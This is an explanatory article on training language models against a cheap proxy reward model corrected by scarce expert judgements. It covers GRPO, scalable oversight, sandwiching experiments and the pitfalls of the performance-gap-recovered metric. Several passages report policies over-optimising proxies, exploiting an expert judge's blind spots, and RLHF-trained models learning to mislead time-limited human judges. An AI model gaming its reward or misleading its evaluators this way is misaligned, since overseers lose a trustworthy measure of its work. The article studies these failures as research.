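# Training a language model with a cheap reward model and few expert judgements: methods and the measurement of sample efficiency

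## The problem, the roles and the two test settings

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes many outputs, a judge scores each one, and an optimiser adjusts the model's weights so that outputs like the high-scoring ones become more likely. For a mathematics problem with a known answer, a few lines of code can act as the judge. A short story or a research plan has no answer key, so a score worth training on has to come from somebody who knows the field. Such people are scarce and expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to have a cheap, less reliable model do most of the scoring and to use the few expert judgements they can afford to correct it.

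The *policy* is the language model being trained. The *expert* is the trusted but costly judge, and the *proxy* is the cheap model that scores outputs during training. The expert's score is the *expert reward*, and the proxy's score is the *proxy reward*. Each time the expert judges an output, it counts as one *expert sample*, regardless of how the researchers use the judgement.

### A hundred thousand scores

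Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested this division of labour in two settings. It is useful because training needs so many scores. In one setting, the policy writes eight outputs for each of eight prompts at each training step, so each step needs 64 scores and a run of 1,600 steps would need 102,400.

Experts who graded for *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional work, took over an hour on average to compare finished pieces of work. Mercor, a company that hires professionals to grade AI outputs, claims an average rate of $86 an hour, Fortune (2026) reports. At an hour each, 100,000 expert judgements would cost $8.6 million and take about fifty working years, while 3,000 would cost $258,000. These estimates are rough and probably too high for short texts. At ten minutes a story, 100,000 judgements would cost about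 $1.4 million. Such sums are possible, since Mercor says it pays its experts about $2 million a day. But they would cover only one run, and a developer who then changed the prompts or the learning rate would have to pay again.

Shlegeris (2024), in *Scalable Oversight as a Quantitative Rather Than Qualitative Problem*, generalises this point. Scalable oversight is the problem of judging an AI system's actions with methods that still work when the system is very capable. Shlegeris focuses on a system that takes very many actions. A person could work out whether any one of them was good, but nobody has time to do this for all of them, so developers will be able to spend only a small part of their oversight budget on each. He thinks this case is more central than the one people usually discuss, in which the system's actions have properties too subtle for any human to grasp. He also expects much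 of the risk to come from early systems that are not far above human ability, and he finds it implausible that developers would miss a dangerous action by one of these systems if they spent the whole project budget examining it.

He grants that "too expensive" and "impossible" amount to the same thing when an action is so subtle that examining it would use up the entire budget. When a reader of the essay asked what it means to understand an action, the reply narrowed the claim. The overseer must be able to tell how good a given answer is, but need not know the best answer. The expert here is in the same position, as a critic who can judge the story but may not be able to write it.

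Shlegeris distinguishes two problems that can arise even when judgements are adequate. Throughput is too low when a fixed budget buys too few judgements. Latency is too high when they arrive too late, which harms online training because the policy must either wait or keep changing before the judge has finished. A proxy eases both problems because it is cheap and fast. Shlegeris also suggests that if larger models learn more from each example, the best strategy may be to buy far fewer labels than developers buy now, at a much higher price each. Whether that works depends on how much training a single expert judgement can support, which the experiments with proxies measure. These experiments assume that a competent expert exists. If nobody could tell good work from bad at any price, experts could not give the proxy reliable corrections.

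### From scores to advantages

A reward model reads an output and returns a numerical score. Some return only the score, while a language model with a grading prompt can first write a critique and derive the score from it. Most of the proxies discussed below are of this second kind.

Ye and Benton train the policy with a method close to Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older method, PPO, trains a second model, often about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect; the optimiser then reinforces outputs that beat the prediction. GRPO saves the memory and computation of that second model. The policy writes a group of G outputs for the same prompt, and the group's average score serves as the expectation. The *advantage* of output i, whose score is r_i, is

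$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation of the scores in the group. If the advantage is positive, the optimiser raises the probability of every token (word or piece of a word) in that output. If it is negative, the optimiser lowers it. A clipping rule limits how much any one update can gain by moving a probability far from its old value.

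For example, the proxy might give four stories for one prompt scores of 62, 70, 74 and 82. The mean is 72 and the standard deviation is 7.2. The table shows the resulting advantages next to those of two invented experts.

| Story | Proxy score | Advantage | Expert 1 score | Advantage | Expert 2 score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62 | −1.39 | 30 | −1.39 | 42 | 0.28 |
| B | 70 | −0.28 | 38 | −0.28 | 38 | −0.28 |
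| C | 74 | 0.28 | 42 | 0.28 | 50 | 1.39 |
| D | 82 | 1.39 | 50 | 1.39 | 30 | −1.39 |

Expert 1 scores every story 32 points below the proxy, but this doesn't affect training because the advantages are identical. Expert 2 also gives a mean score of 40 but ranks story D last, while a policy trained on the proxy's scores would learn to write more stories like D. So a proxy can score outputs far too high and still be a good substitute for an expert, if its scores differ between outputs for the same prompt by the same amounts as the expert's. In one of Ye and Benton's methods, a language model writes a new grading rubric for the proxy, with instructions to aim for agreement on advantage rather than on absolute reward.

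Dividing by the standard deviation can turn a small difference in scores into a large advantage. If the four scores had been 71, 71, 71 and 73, the last story would have received an advantage of 1.73, more than story D received for its eight-point lead. When the outputs are about equally good, a small random error in the proxy's scores can therefore steer training. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists this effect among the method's trade-offs. It also notes that GRPO often uses many more outputs per prompt than other methods, because it values each output only by comparison with the others in its group. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 for each question. Larger groups give a steadier average but require more scores.

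A policy learns whatever the proxy rewards, including what it rewards by mistake. Proxy reward and expert reward may rise together for a while, but eventually the policy finds features that the proxy overrates. After that, the proxy reward keeps rising while the expert reward falls. This stage is called *over-optimisation*.

A proxy reward model can agree well with experts before training and still become unreliable once a policy is trained against it. The automated grader that accompanies *GDPval* agreed with human experts 66% of the time, close to the 71% rate at which the experts agreed with one another. But that agreement was measured on a fixed set of deliverables, not on the outputs of a policy being trained to score well with that grader. The usual precaution is a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from drifting away from the starting model. Ye and Benton omit this penalty in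 their story-writing setting, so they have to rely on stopping training in time and repairing the proxy.

### A strong model in the expert's place

To test how well a few expert samples work, one has to compare the result with full expert supervision, which is too expensive to obtain. *Sandwiching* is an experimental design that avoids this problem. *The Case for Aligning Narrowly Superhuman Models* (Cotra, 2021) proposed choosing a task at which a model's ability lies between that of two groups of people, then looking for a procedure that lets the less able group get as much out of the model as the more able group can. In one of its examples, software engineers first train a model to write short functions, and people who cannot program then try to match the result.

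*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) sets stricter rules. The non-experts may not use any help from the experts, including existing written material. The experts take part only at the end of each cycle, when they compare the model with one trained under their own careful supervision. If the approach succeeds, people will eventually have a procedure they can trust when no expert is available.

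Their first experiment relaxed these rules. It used multiple-choice questions, so that an answer key could replace the experts, and the participants talked to a fixed model without training it. With help from this unreliable assistant, participants scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. The results show that suitable tasks exist and that people can get more from a flawed model than it gives by default. They provide little evidence about reinforcement learning, because no policy was learning to exploit anyone's judgement.

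Ye and Benton keep the checkable reference but assign the roles differently. A stronger language model acts as the expert, which makes expert judgements plentiful enough to train a policy on them throughout. That policy is the upper reference, and the *performance gap recovered* is the share of the distance to it that a method with fewer expert judgements covers. The proxy replaces the non-experts. The expert gives a limited number of critiques during training instead of taking part only at the end. Ye and Benton aim to consult the expert less often, whereas Bowman and colleagues hoped to do without it.

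Replacing the human experts with a language model loses some features of the original problem. Cotra warned that a project without human feedback probably does not count as the kind of work she had in mind, because she worried that such a task is not hard enough to specify. Ye and Benton concede that a language model simplifies actual expert preferences, although they find its critiques and scores quite variable. A single model under a single prompt also does not reproduce the disagreements among a panel of professionals. Because the model answers almost immediately, the experiments test the throughput limit Shlegeris describes but hardly test the latency limit.

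### Stories and experiment plans

In both settings, the proxy is the same model as the policy, so it is no more capable than the policy was before training. Any improvement in the policy must come from the expert's corrections or from the fact that a model can sometimes recognise better work than it normally writes.

| | Creative writing | Alignment research |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and proxy | Qwen3-8B | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
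| Expert | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5, with high thinking |
| Output | Short story of 1,000 words on a given topic | Plan of 1,000 words for a first experiment |
| Training set | 500 prompts | About 300 research proposals |
| Evaluation set | 150 prompts | 60 research proposals |
| Score | 0 to 100 | 0 to 100 |

Qwen3-8B is a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with about eight billion parameters. Its brief instructions are to write an engaging, creative and original story on a suggested topic. The much more specific grading prompt for Opus 4.1 describes a critic who insists on logical coherence and technical skill, dislikes clichés and explicit philosophical musing, and has no preference among themes. Opus 4.1 writes a *grading trace*, which consists of a detailed critique citing specific passages, then reasoning about the score, then the score itself. It must use the full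 scale and calibrate its scores finely enough that a difference of one or two points is meaningful. Fine calibration suits GRPO, which can turn such a small difference into a large advantage.

The other task comes from alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems behave as people intend. Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, receives a specialist's short proposal and has to plan the best first experiment for it. The plan should specify the models, data and measures so that a researcher could follow it exactly and finish in about a week on a budget of $30,000 a month. It must also justify the choice of experiment by how much the researcher would learn for the time spent.

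Opus 4.5 then writes a report on the plan's strengths and weaknesses and gives it a score. On the scale in its prompt, 0 is what an uninformed outsider might write, 50 is the work of a median alignment researcher, and 100 is that of a world-class one. Opus 4.5 is instructed to treat the plan's claims with reasonable suspicion and to lower the score if the plan breaks off. The score is based only on the text, so a high score means that Opus 4.5 found the plan convincing, not that the experiment would work. The expert may use up to 32,000 tokens for reasoning and another 32,000 for its answer, while the proxy is limited to 16,000 in total, so the expert's judgement is more expensive even though both are language models.

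All four models date from 2025, and their makers have since released newer ones. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company retired Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2026 and has scheduled Opus 4.5 for retirement in January 2027; Haiku 4.5 is still active, but Haiku 5.5 is out. Requests to a retired model fail, so nobody can now repeat the story-writing experiments with the same expert through Anthropic's own interface. Alibaba followed Qwen3 with Qwen3.5, a family of eight open-weights models described in *Qwen3.5 Outperforms Bigger Models, Leads Vision Benchmarks*, and then with Qwen3.6. The Decoder reports Alibaba's claim that one Qwen3.6 model beats its Qwen3.5 predecessor at agentic coding.

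### The loop in outline

If a proxy goes wrong because the policy has moved away from the outputs on which the two judges agreed, the natural remedy is to correct it on the outputs that the policy writes now. *DeepSeekMath* already contains a procedure of this sort. Its authors reasoned that an old reward model may not be good enough to supervise a policy that has since improved, so they kept training it on new outputs, mixed with 10% of the earlier data. Mathematics made this cheap, because a rule that checks answers can supply the labels. For stories and research plans every new label costs an expert sample, and Ye and Benton arrange the training around that cost:

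1. The policy trains against the proxy reward, with no expert judgement in the update itself.
2. The researchers stop the run when over-optimisation sets in.
3. The expert writes critiques and scores for a fresh batch of the policy's outputs.
4. The researchers use these to update the proxy, either by changing its prompt or by training its weights further.
5. The policy resumes from the weights it had reached, now against the updated proxy, until the next stop.

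## Setting the floor and ceiling and computing the gap recovered

Suppose a policy gains 13 points of expert reward after training with a corrected proxy. To decide whether that is a lot, one has to know how much it could have gained. The performance gap recovered (PGR) settles this with two reference performances, a floor and a ceiling:

$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{\text{method} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

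A method that ends at the floor gets 0, and one that reaches the ceiling gets 1, or 100%. Negative values and values above 100% are possible. The formula doesn't specify which floor and ceiling to use, so researchers who choose differently can get very different percentages for the same trained model.

### Two kinds of floor

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced PGR to study a related problem, in which people have to supervise models more capable than themselves. They used a small language model in place of the people. First they fine-tuned the small model on correct labels and measured its accuracy, which is the floor. Then they fine-tuned a large model on the small model's labels for new examples, mistakes included. Finally they fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct labels to get the ceiling.

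With this floor, a student that imitated its teacher perfectly would have a PGR of 0, so a positive PGR means that the large model has become better than its teacher. GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks when a GPT-2-level model supervised it. Students usually recovered only about 10% when predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, which is what a reward model does.

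In a classification task, giving a label and doing the task are the same thing, so a single accuracy measures both the quality of the small model's labels for training and its own performance. In story writing, a model's skill at scoring stories can't be measured on the same scale as the quality of the stories. Ye and Benton therefore use the policy before training as the floor and the same policy trained directly on expert rewards as the ceiling. PGR is the fraction of the improvement from floor to ceiling that a method achieves. A PGR of zero means that training didn't improve the policy, and a negative PGR means that training made it worse.

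An example from mathematics shows how far the two conventions can diverge. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, trained models to reason by having them imitate the worked solutions of smaller models. They report a "reasoning gap recovered", which is PGR with the small teacher as the floor and the student trained by reinforcement learning as the ceiling. One teacher, with half a billion parameters, solved 32.2% of the problems in a test called MATH500. Its student, with seven billion, solved 60.2% before training, 52.0% after imitating the teacher, and 80.2% after reinforcement learning instead. The published figure for the imitation is

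$$\frac{52.0-32.2}{80.2-32.2} = 41\%$$

With the student's own starting score as the floor, it would be

$$\frac{52.0-60.2}{80.2-60.2} = -41\%$$

The student's score had fallen by eight points, yet the published percentage makes the result look like a moderate success. The choice of floor matters much less when the teacher and student start at about the same level. A larger teacher, which solved 59.0%, brought the same student to 79.0% when the researchers kept only the teacher's correct solutions. The gap recovered is 94% with either floor.

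Burns and colleagues' floor suits their question of whether a student can surpass its teacher. A developer deciding whether a training run is worthwhile needs to know whether the student improved, which requires the other floor. Most recent work still measures from the teacher. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026), a theoretical study of linear regression, uses PGR to measure how well a student learns from a weak teacher, with the teacher's error as the floor. Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, also measure from the teacher. Three of the six earlier training methods they tested on a reading-comprehension task had a negative PGR. With their floor, this means that the student ended below its teacher, but it does not show whether the student improved. Percentages from these studies are not comparable with those from Ye and Benton.

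### The ceiling run

Ye and Benton's ceiling runs used on the order of 100,000 expert samples and raised expert reward by 39 points for stories and 18 points for experiment plans. One percentage point of PGR is therefore worth 0.39 points for stories and 0.18 for plans. A method that recovers 35% of the gap gains 13.7 points for stories but only 6.3 for plans.

These runs had no natural stopping point, and with further training the policy fell into mode collapse, in which a model writes much the same thing every time. Ye and Benton stopped the runs by hand according to how far the collapse had gone, and took the expert reward at that point as the maximum achievable performance. A different stopping point would have changed every percentage they report. The 13.7 points would be 40% of the gap if they had stopped the story run at a gain of 34 points, and 30% if they had stopped it at 45. Reporting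 PGR at two or three stopping points would show how much the results depend on this choice.

The ceiling run also ended under a different rule from the runs it is compared with. Some of those runs ended because expert reward had stopped rising, and others because training had become unstable. A method might therefore recover 100% of the gap partly because its run could continue longer than the ceiling run.

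"Ceiling" is too strong a word, since it refers to the result of one training procedure and a different procedure may do better. A PGR above 100% is therefore not necessarily a mistake. In *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning*, Yang, Ma and Liu (2024) trained Llama2-70b on competition mathematics with help from smaller models and without any correct answers. On the two hardest levels of problems, it did better than their ceiling, a copy trained on the correct solutions.

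### Training on the uncorrected proxy

A policy can also improve by training on the proxy alone. Ye and Benton gave the proxy the same grading prompt as the expert and trained the policy on its scores without correcting the proxy. Over-optimisation began within a few hundred steps. Before that, the policy had recovered 8% of the gap (3.1 points) for stories and 39% (7.0 points) for plans.

To find these figures, they had the expert score the policy's outputs every 50 to 100 steps, stopped once expert reward began to fall, and went back to the previous checkpoint (saved copy of the policy). The figures therefore describe training on an uncorrected proxy, with the expert's scores determining when to stop. A developer without an expert would not have known when to stop and would probably have trained past the peak in expert reward.

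Burns and colleagues had a similar problem. Their student models began to copy the teacher's mistakes as training went on. Stopping at the best moment, judged by the correct labels, raised PGR over the end of training by about 5 percentage points for reward modelling and 15 for language tasks. They called this cheating and did not count it as a valid method, because nobody has correct labels in the situation they were imitating. Ye and Benton may consult an expert because they assume one is available, but these checks use expert samples, so their baseline requires some too.

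They also tried a method that leaves the policy's weights alone and uses the expert's critiques to rewrite the policy's instructions. With budgets from hundreds to thousands of expert samples, it recovered none of the gap for stories and 25% for plans. Together with the 39% recovered by the uncorrected proxy, this suggests that a good part of the gap for plans is easy to close. Haiku 4.5 can apparently write better plans than it does by default and recognise them well enough to reward them.

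To decide whether correcting the proxy is worth the trouble, one needs to know the gain over the uncorrected run. If that run has a PGR of b and the corrected method has a PGR of P, then taking the uncorrected run as the floor changes the method's result to

$$P' = \frac{P-b}{1-b}$$

The table shows the share of the gap recovered by the methods that correct the proxy by changing its prompt. The best of these recovered about 35% in both settings.

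| | Stories | Plans |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from untrained policy to ceiling | 39 points | 18 points |
| Uncorrected proxy | 8% (3.1 points) | 39% (7.0 points) |
| Corrected by prompt | 35% (13.7 points) | 35% (6.3 points) |
| Corrected by prompt, with the uncorrected run as floor | 29% | −7% |

So the same 35% is a substantial improvement for stories but no improvement for plans. Ye and Benton acknowledge this in their text, but the abstract gives "up to 35%" for both settings. The choice of floor hardly changes the results for their strongest methods. A result of 80% for stories becomes 78%, and 100% stays at 100%.

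We cannot conclude from the −7% that correcting the proxy did harm, because the two results for plans differ by only 0.7 points on a scale of 100. When Opus 4.1 grades the same story repeatedly, its scores have a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points. If Opus 4.5 varies as much, and it grades one plan for each of the 60 evaluation proposals, this variation alone gives the difference between the two averages a standard error of about 0.8 points.

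Chance also affects training. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, and they report significant variation between runs that differed only in the random seed, though they say it is small relative to the differences between methods. That is reassuring when comparing 35% with 80%, but much less so when comparing 35% with 39%. They also studied only two tasks and two sets of models, because reinforcement learning is expensive. The uncorrected proxy did so poorly in one setting and so well in the other that there is little basis for predicting how it would do in a third.

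### When the percentage misleads

PGR divides by the gap, so a small gap magnifies small differences. In one of Yuan and colleagues' comparisons, the teacher solved 77.8% of the 500 MATH500 problems and the ceiling model solved 80.6%. Two versions of their method solved 80.0% and 80.8%, a difference of four problems, but the reported PGRs are 79% and 107%. Yang and colleagues report a PGR of −26% for a student that solved eight fewer problems than its teacher on a set of 500 (10.0% against 11.6%).

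If the floor is above the ceiling, the denominator is negative and better students get lower recovery values. This happened to Yuan and colleagues on a test of competition problems, where the teacher scored 65.0% and the ceiling model only 60.0%. A student that scored 57.5% had a recovery of 150%, while one that scored 62.5% had a recovery of 50%. Ye and Benton avoid this because their floor and ceiling are the same policy before and after a successful training run. Their gaps of 39 and 18 points are also large enough to keep the ratio fairly stable.

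Similar percentages of the gap recovered can also reflect different gains in accuracy. Lang and colleagues trained the same large model on science questions with labels from two different teachers. Plain fine-tuning recovered 46% of the gap with the weaker teacher, an improvement of 13.2 percentage points over that teacher's accuracy, and 45% with the stronger teacher, an improvement of 4.3 points.

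Yang and colleagues are more critical of PGR. They calculated it for several weak teachers and concluded that the variations "do not provide meaningful insights", so they used test accuracy for their main results. Their figures for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, help to explain why. In each row of the table, Llama2-70b learned from all the teacher's solutions. The gaps are calculated from the published percentages, which imply a ceiling of about 72%.

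| Teacher | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Gain over teacher | Gap | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2b | 25.2% | 29.0% | 3.9 points | 46.8 points | 8% |
| Llama2-7b | 33.8% | 42.4% | 8.6 points | 38.1 points | 22% |
| Mistral-7b | 59.5% | 61.3% | 1.8 points | 12.4 points | 15% |

The student that learned from Mistral-7b improved on its teacher less than half as much as Gemma-2b's student did, but its PGR is almost twice as high because Mistral-7b started so close to the ceiling. Anyone who wanted the most accurate student would choose Mistral-7b as the teacher, and could see that from the third column without calculating PGR. This criticism applies mainly to comparisons where the floor changes between rows. Within one of Ye and Benton's settings, the floor and ceiling are fixed, so PGR ranks the methods exactly as their expert rewards do. The problems arise when readers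 compare the two settings. Lang and colleagues print accuracy next to every PGR, which takes one extra column and would prevent most of the misreadings described here.

Even an accurate PGR doesn't show whether the strong model would have done better by learning directly from the scarce correct labels. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) measures this with the *outperforming ratio*, which is the error of a strong model trained directly on the few correct labels divided by the error of one trained on a weak teacher's labels. If the ratio is below 1, direct training gives the better result and also takes less computation.

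Their theory makes it possible to calculate both measures for the same case. The models in it are linear regressions. The teacher uses d_w features of the data, the student uses d_s, and d_o measures how far the two sets overlap. The teacher learns from n correct but noisy labels and then labels N further examples for the student. If both sets of features fit the task well, the errors, in units of the label noise, are:

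| Model | Error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher (floor) | d_w / (n − d_w − 1) | 1.005 |
| Student trained on the teacher's labels | [d_o + (d_s/N)(d_w − d_o)] / (n − d_w − 1) | 0.458 |
| Student trained directly on the n labels | d_s / (n − d_s − 1) | 0.334 |
| Student trained on n + N correct labels (ceiling) | d_s / (n + N) | 0.010 |

The example uses 200 features for the teacher, 100 for the student and an overlap of 90, as in one of Dong and colleagues' simulations, together with 400 correct labels and 10,000 from the teacher. PGR is a respectable (1.005 − 0.458)/(1.005 − 0.010), or 55%, but the outperforming ratio is 0.334/0.458, or 0.73, so the student would have done better learning from the 400 correct labels alone. The student inherits the teacher's errors wherever their features overlap, and more labels from the teacher will not remove them. In Dong and colleagues' simulation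 with this overlap, the student also surpassed its teacher but not the directly trained model.

This theory describes regression, and although its numbers do not carry over to reinforcement learning, the same comparison applies. A method that uses 3,000 expert samples to correct a proxy should at least beat a policy trained directly on 3,000 expert scores. In the story setting, those scores would last about 47 steps.

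### One judge for training and evaluation

Burns and colleagues train their ceiling model on correct labels, so a PGR of 100% on their language tasks means that the student answers as many questions correctly as that model. In Ye and Benton's story setting, Opus 4.1 replaces correct labels throughout. Its scores train the ceiling policy and measure each method's performance, and its critiques correct the proxy. A PGR of 100% therefore means that Opus 4.1 gives the policy's stories the same average score as the ceiling policy's stories. Human readers might rate both sets of stories lower than Opus 4.1 does.

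Using separate prompts for evaluation does not remove this difficulty. New prompts would expose a policy that had only learned to handle the topics in its training set, but not one that had found a trick that impresses this particular judge on any topic. Over-optimisation against the proxy shows up in the expert reward. When the expert gives the rewards, the experiment has no further judge to reveal over-optimisation against the expert, so a policy that exploits the expert's blind spots appears to be improving.

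The mode collapse in the ceiling runs may be a case of this. Opus 4.1 grades one story at a time, so its scores can't reflect whether the policy has written nearly the same story for other prompts. Ye and Benton saw the repetition and ended the runs because of it. If expert reward had dropped as the outputs grew alike, they could have stopped at its peak. They relied on their own judgement instead, which suggests that they cared about variety and that the expert's scores did not adequately measure it.

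Such exploitation could make a method look either worse or better than it is. Suppose that 10 of the 39 points in the story setting came from tricks that work only on Opus 4.1, leaving 29 points of real improvement. A method that gained 13.7 points through better writing alone would have recovered 47% of the real gap, although its reported PGR is 35%. If 10 of its 13.7 points came from the same tricks, it would have recovered only 13%. The second possibility is a serious one because a proxy that has learned from Opus 4.1's critiques may well have picked up some quirks of that model's judgements.

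Training and evaluation also overlap in a smaller way. For the methods that change the proxy's prompt, Ye and Benton generated several candidate prompts and kept those that made the proxy's scores agree best with the expert's. In the story setting, they measured this agreement on outputs for 50 prompts from the evaluation set. The policy never trained on those 50 prompts and the selection conveys little information, so the effect on PGR is probably slight. Burns and colleagues also consulted the correct labels many times while developing their methods, but they held out their largest model and about half of the language tasks throughout.

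Replacing the simulated expert with people would make the evaluation more realistic, but the model could still learn to mislead them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) trained language models for human approval on question-answering and programming tasks. The models became better at convincing the judges, who worked under a time limit, but not at doing the tasks correctly, so the judges accepted wrong answers more often than before. Wen and colleagues could detect this because they had correct answers to compare with the judges' opinions. For a story or a research plan, approval would be the only measure available, and a rise in it would look like success even if the work had not improved. The ceiling run would be especially vulnerable, since it puts the most optimisation pressure on the judges and needs so many judgements that each would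 have to be quick.

Researchers could partly check the result with a second judge that took no part in training, such as a panel of readers or a model from another developer. The second judge would score the outputs of the untrained policy, the ceiling policy and the policy under test, and the researchers would recalculate PGR from those scores. If the ceiling policy's lead over the untrained policy shrank sharply, much of the original gap would have been specific to the first judge. For experiment plans, researchers could run a more direct test by carrying out a few from each policy and seeing which ones they learned something from.

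## Testing whether the proxy agrees with the expert

A developer can compute PGR only after a training run. Before training, the developer can have the expert and the proxy score the same outputs and compare the scores. This uses expert samples, but it gives an early indication of which proxies are worth using.

### Advantage correlation

GRPO uses only advantages, so Ye and Benton compare the two judges' advantages rather than their scores. For each prompt they collect several of the policy's outputs and calculate every output's advantage twice, once from the expert's scores (A_exp) and once from the proxy's (A_pr). The *advantage correlation* is the correlation between the two, computed within each prompt and then averaged over prompts:

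$$\rho = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{\mathbb{E}_{y}[A_{\mathrm{exp}}A_{\mathrm{pr}}\mid x]}{\sigma[A_{\mathrm{exp}}\mid x]\;\sigma[A_{\mathrm{pr}}\mid x]}\right]$$

Here x is a prompt, y is an output, and σ is the standard deviation over the outputs for one prompt. The correlation is 1 if the proxy's scores rise and fall in proportion to the expert's, and −1 if they do the exact opposite. An invented example with four outputs for one prompt shows the calculation:

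| Output | Expert score | Expert advantage | Proxy score | Proxy advantage | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | −0.45 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 70 | 0.45 | 85 | 1.41 | 0.63 |
| C | 50 | −1.34 | 75 | −1.41 | 1.90 |
| D | 80 | 1.34 | 80 | 0 | 0 |

The products average 0.63, which is also the correlation because both sets of advantages have a standard deviation of 1. The proxy correctly puts C last, but it gives the best output, D, an advantage of zero. A policy trained on these scores would write more outputs like B and fewer like C, and would learn nothing from D.

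Correlating the raw scores of all outputs at once can give a very different result. In the next example, two prompts have two stories each, and two proxies score all four stories.

| Story | Expert | Proxy 1 | Proxy 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sea voyage, first | 30 | 55 | 80 |
| Sea voyage, second | 40 | 50 | 85 |
| Family dinner, first | 70 | 85 | 50 |
| Family dinner, second | 80 | 80 | 55 |
| Raw-score correlation | | 0.92 | −0.92 |
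| Advantage correlation | | −1 | 1 |

Proxy 1 looks excellent on raw scores because, like the expert, it scores the dinner stories higher than the sea stories. But for each prompt it gives the worse story the higher score, so training on its scores would make the policy worse. Proxy 2 has a strong bias towards sea stories, which does no harm because GRPO never compares stories across prompts. Ye and Benton warn of this kind of bias, in which one judge systematically favours certain groups of outputs.

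### Why agreement should lead to improvement

The argument for advantage correlation is based on a short derivation. Let J_exp be the average expert reward of the policy's outputs, and let π(y|x) be the probability that the policy writes output y for prompt x.

1. Training doesn't change the expert's score for any given output. It only changes how often the policy writes that output, so the change in average expert reward is

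$$\Delta J_{\mathrm{exp}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\sum_{y}\Delta\pi(y\mid x)\,R_{\mathrm{exp}}(x,y)\Big]$$

2. Suppose that one training step shifts each output's probability in proportion to its proxy advantage, with a small step size η:

$$\Delta\pi(y\mid x) \approx \eta\,\pi(y\mid x)\,A_{\mathrm{pr}}(x,y)$$

3. Putting this into the first equation gives η times the average product of expert reward and proxy advantage:

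$$\Delta J_{\mathrm{exp}} \approx \eta\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[R_{\mathrm{exp}}A_{\mathrm{pr}}\big]$$

4. The proxy advantages for each prompt average zero, so subtracting the expert's mean score for that prompt changes nothing. If the proxy advantages also have a standard deviation of 1, the result is

$$\Delta J_{\mathrm{exp}} \approx \eta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\sigma_{\mathrm{exp}}(x)\,\rho(x)\big]$$

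where σ_exp(x) is the standard deviation of the expert's scores for prompt x and ρ(x) is the correlation for that prompt.

In the example with outputs A to D, suppose the policy writes each with probability 25% and η is 0.1. One training step on the proxy's scores raises the probability of B to 28.5%, lowers that of C to 21.5%, and raises the average expert reward from 65 to 65.7. A step on the expert's own scores would have raised it to 66.1, so the proxy achieves 63% of that improvement. For a single prompt, this share always equals the correlation.

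Averaging the correlation over prompts loses some information, because the predicted gain gives more weight to prompts where the expert's scores vary more. Suppose the correlation is 0.8 on a prompt where the expert's scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, and −0.4 on another where they have a standard deviation of 10. The advantage correlation is positive, at 0.2, but the average of σ_exp(x)ρ(x) is −1.2, which predicts a loss. Researchers can calculate both numbers from the same scores.

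The derivation depends on several assumptions:

- The step is small, so that each probability changes in simple proportion to the advantage.
- Each output's probability changes independently of the others. In a real model all outputs depend on the same weights, so making one story likelier also makes similar stories likelier.
- The optimiser applies the same step size to every output. The clipping in GRPO and the Adam optimiser, which scales each weight's update separately, both depart from this.
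- The sampled prompts and outputs represent those that the policy will meet and write during training.
- To forecast more than one step, the two judges must continue to agree as the policy changes.

Ye and Benton also describe a version that doesn't assume independence. They substitute the expert's scores into the gradient calculation to find the direction in which the weights would have to move to raise expert reward, then measure how far the actual update moved the weights in that direction. This requires expert scores for the training outputs and access to the model's gradients, whereas the correlation requires only two sets of scores.

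### Why the forecast fails

With the original grading prompts, the proxies' advantages correlated positively with the expert's, which is consistent with the early gains from training on uncorrected proxies. But when Ye and Benton added up the predicted changes over a story-writing run, the forecast was much too optimistic. It nearly always predicted an increase, even while the measured expert reward was falling. The gradient-based version predicted a decrease at around step 560, but a far smaller one than occurred. That version doesn't assume independence, so the assumption can't be the only cause of the error.

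Expert reward may fall much faster than it rises. Better plots and fresher sentences raise it gradually, while incoherence, hallucination or excessive length can ruin nearly every output within a few training steps. In one run, expert reward dropped sharply at step 700 because the stories became extremely long and began switching between languages.

A made-up example shows why an average would miss this. Suppose one story in a thousand rambles on to the length limit, the proxy gives such stories an advantage of 2, and the expert scores them 60 points below average. They contribute 0.001 × 2 × (−60) = −0.12 to the average product in step 3. If the other stories contribute +7, the forecast is clearly positive, and a sample of 1,000 stories would contain only about one rambling story. But with a step size of 0.1, the share of rambling stories grows by about 20% at every step. If their advantage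 stays at 2, they make up almost 10% of the output after 25 steps and contribute about −11, so the expert reward is now falling.

Agreement also declines in less dramatic ways. Ye and Benton took proxies from successive rounds of further training on expert critiques and used each to train a fresh copy of the original policy. Near the starting point, all the proxies agreed with the expert about equally well, so measuring agreement only there could not have distinguished them. After several hundred steps, the proxies from later rounds agreed with the expert consistently better. The policies trained on the proxies from rounds two and three recovered the whole gap, but the one trained on the first did not. The first proxy had learned only from the original policy's outputs, so its agreement with the expert was good at first but declined as the new policy trained.

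### Measuring the correlation and using it

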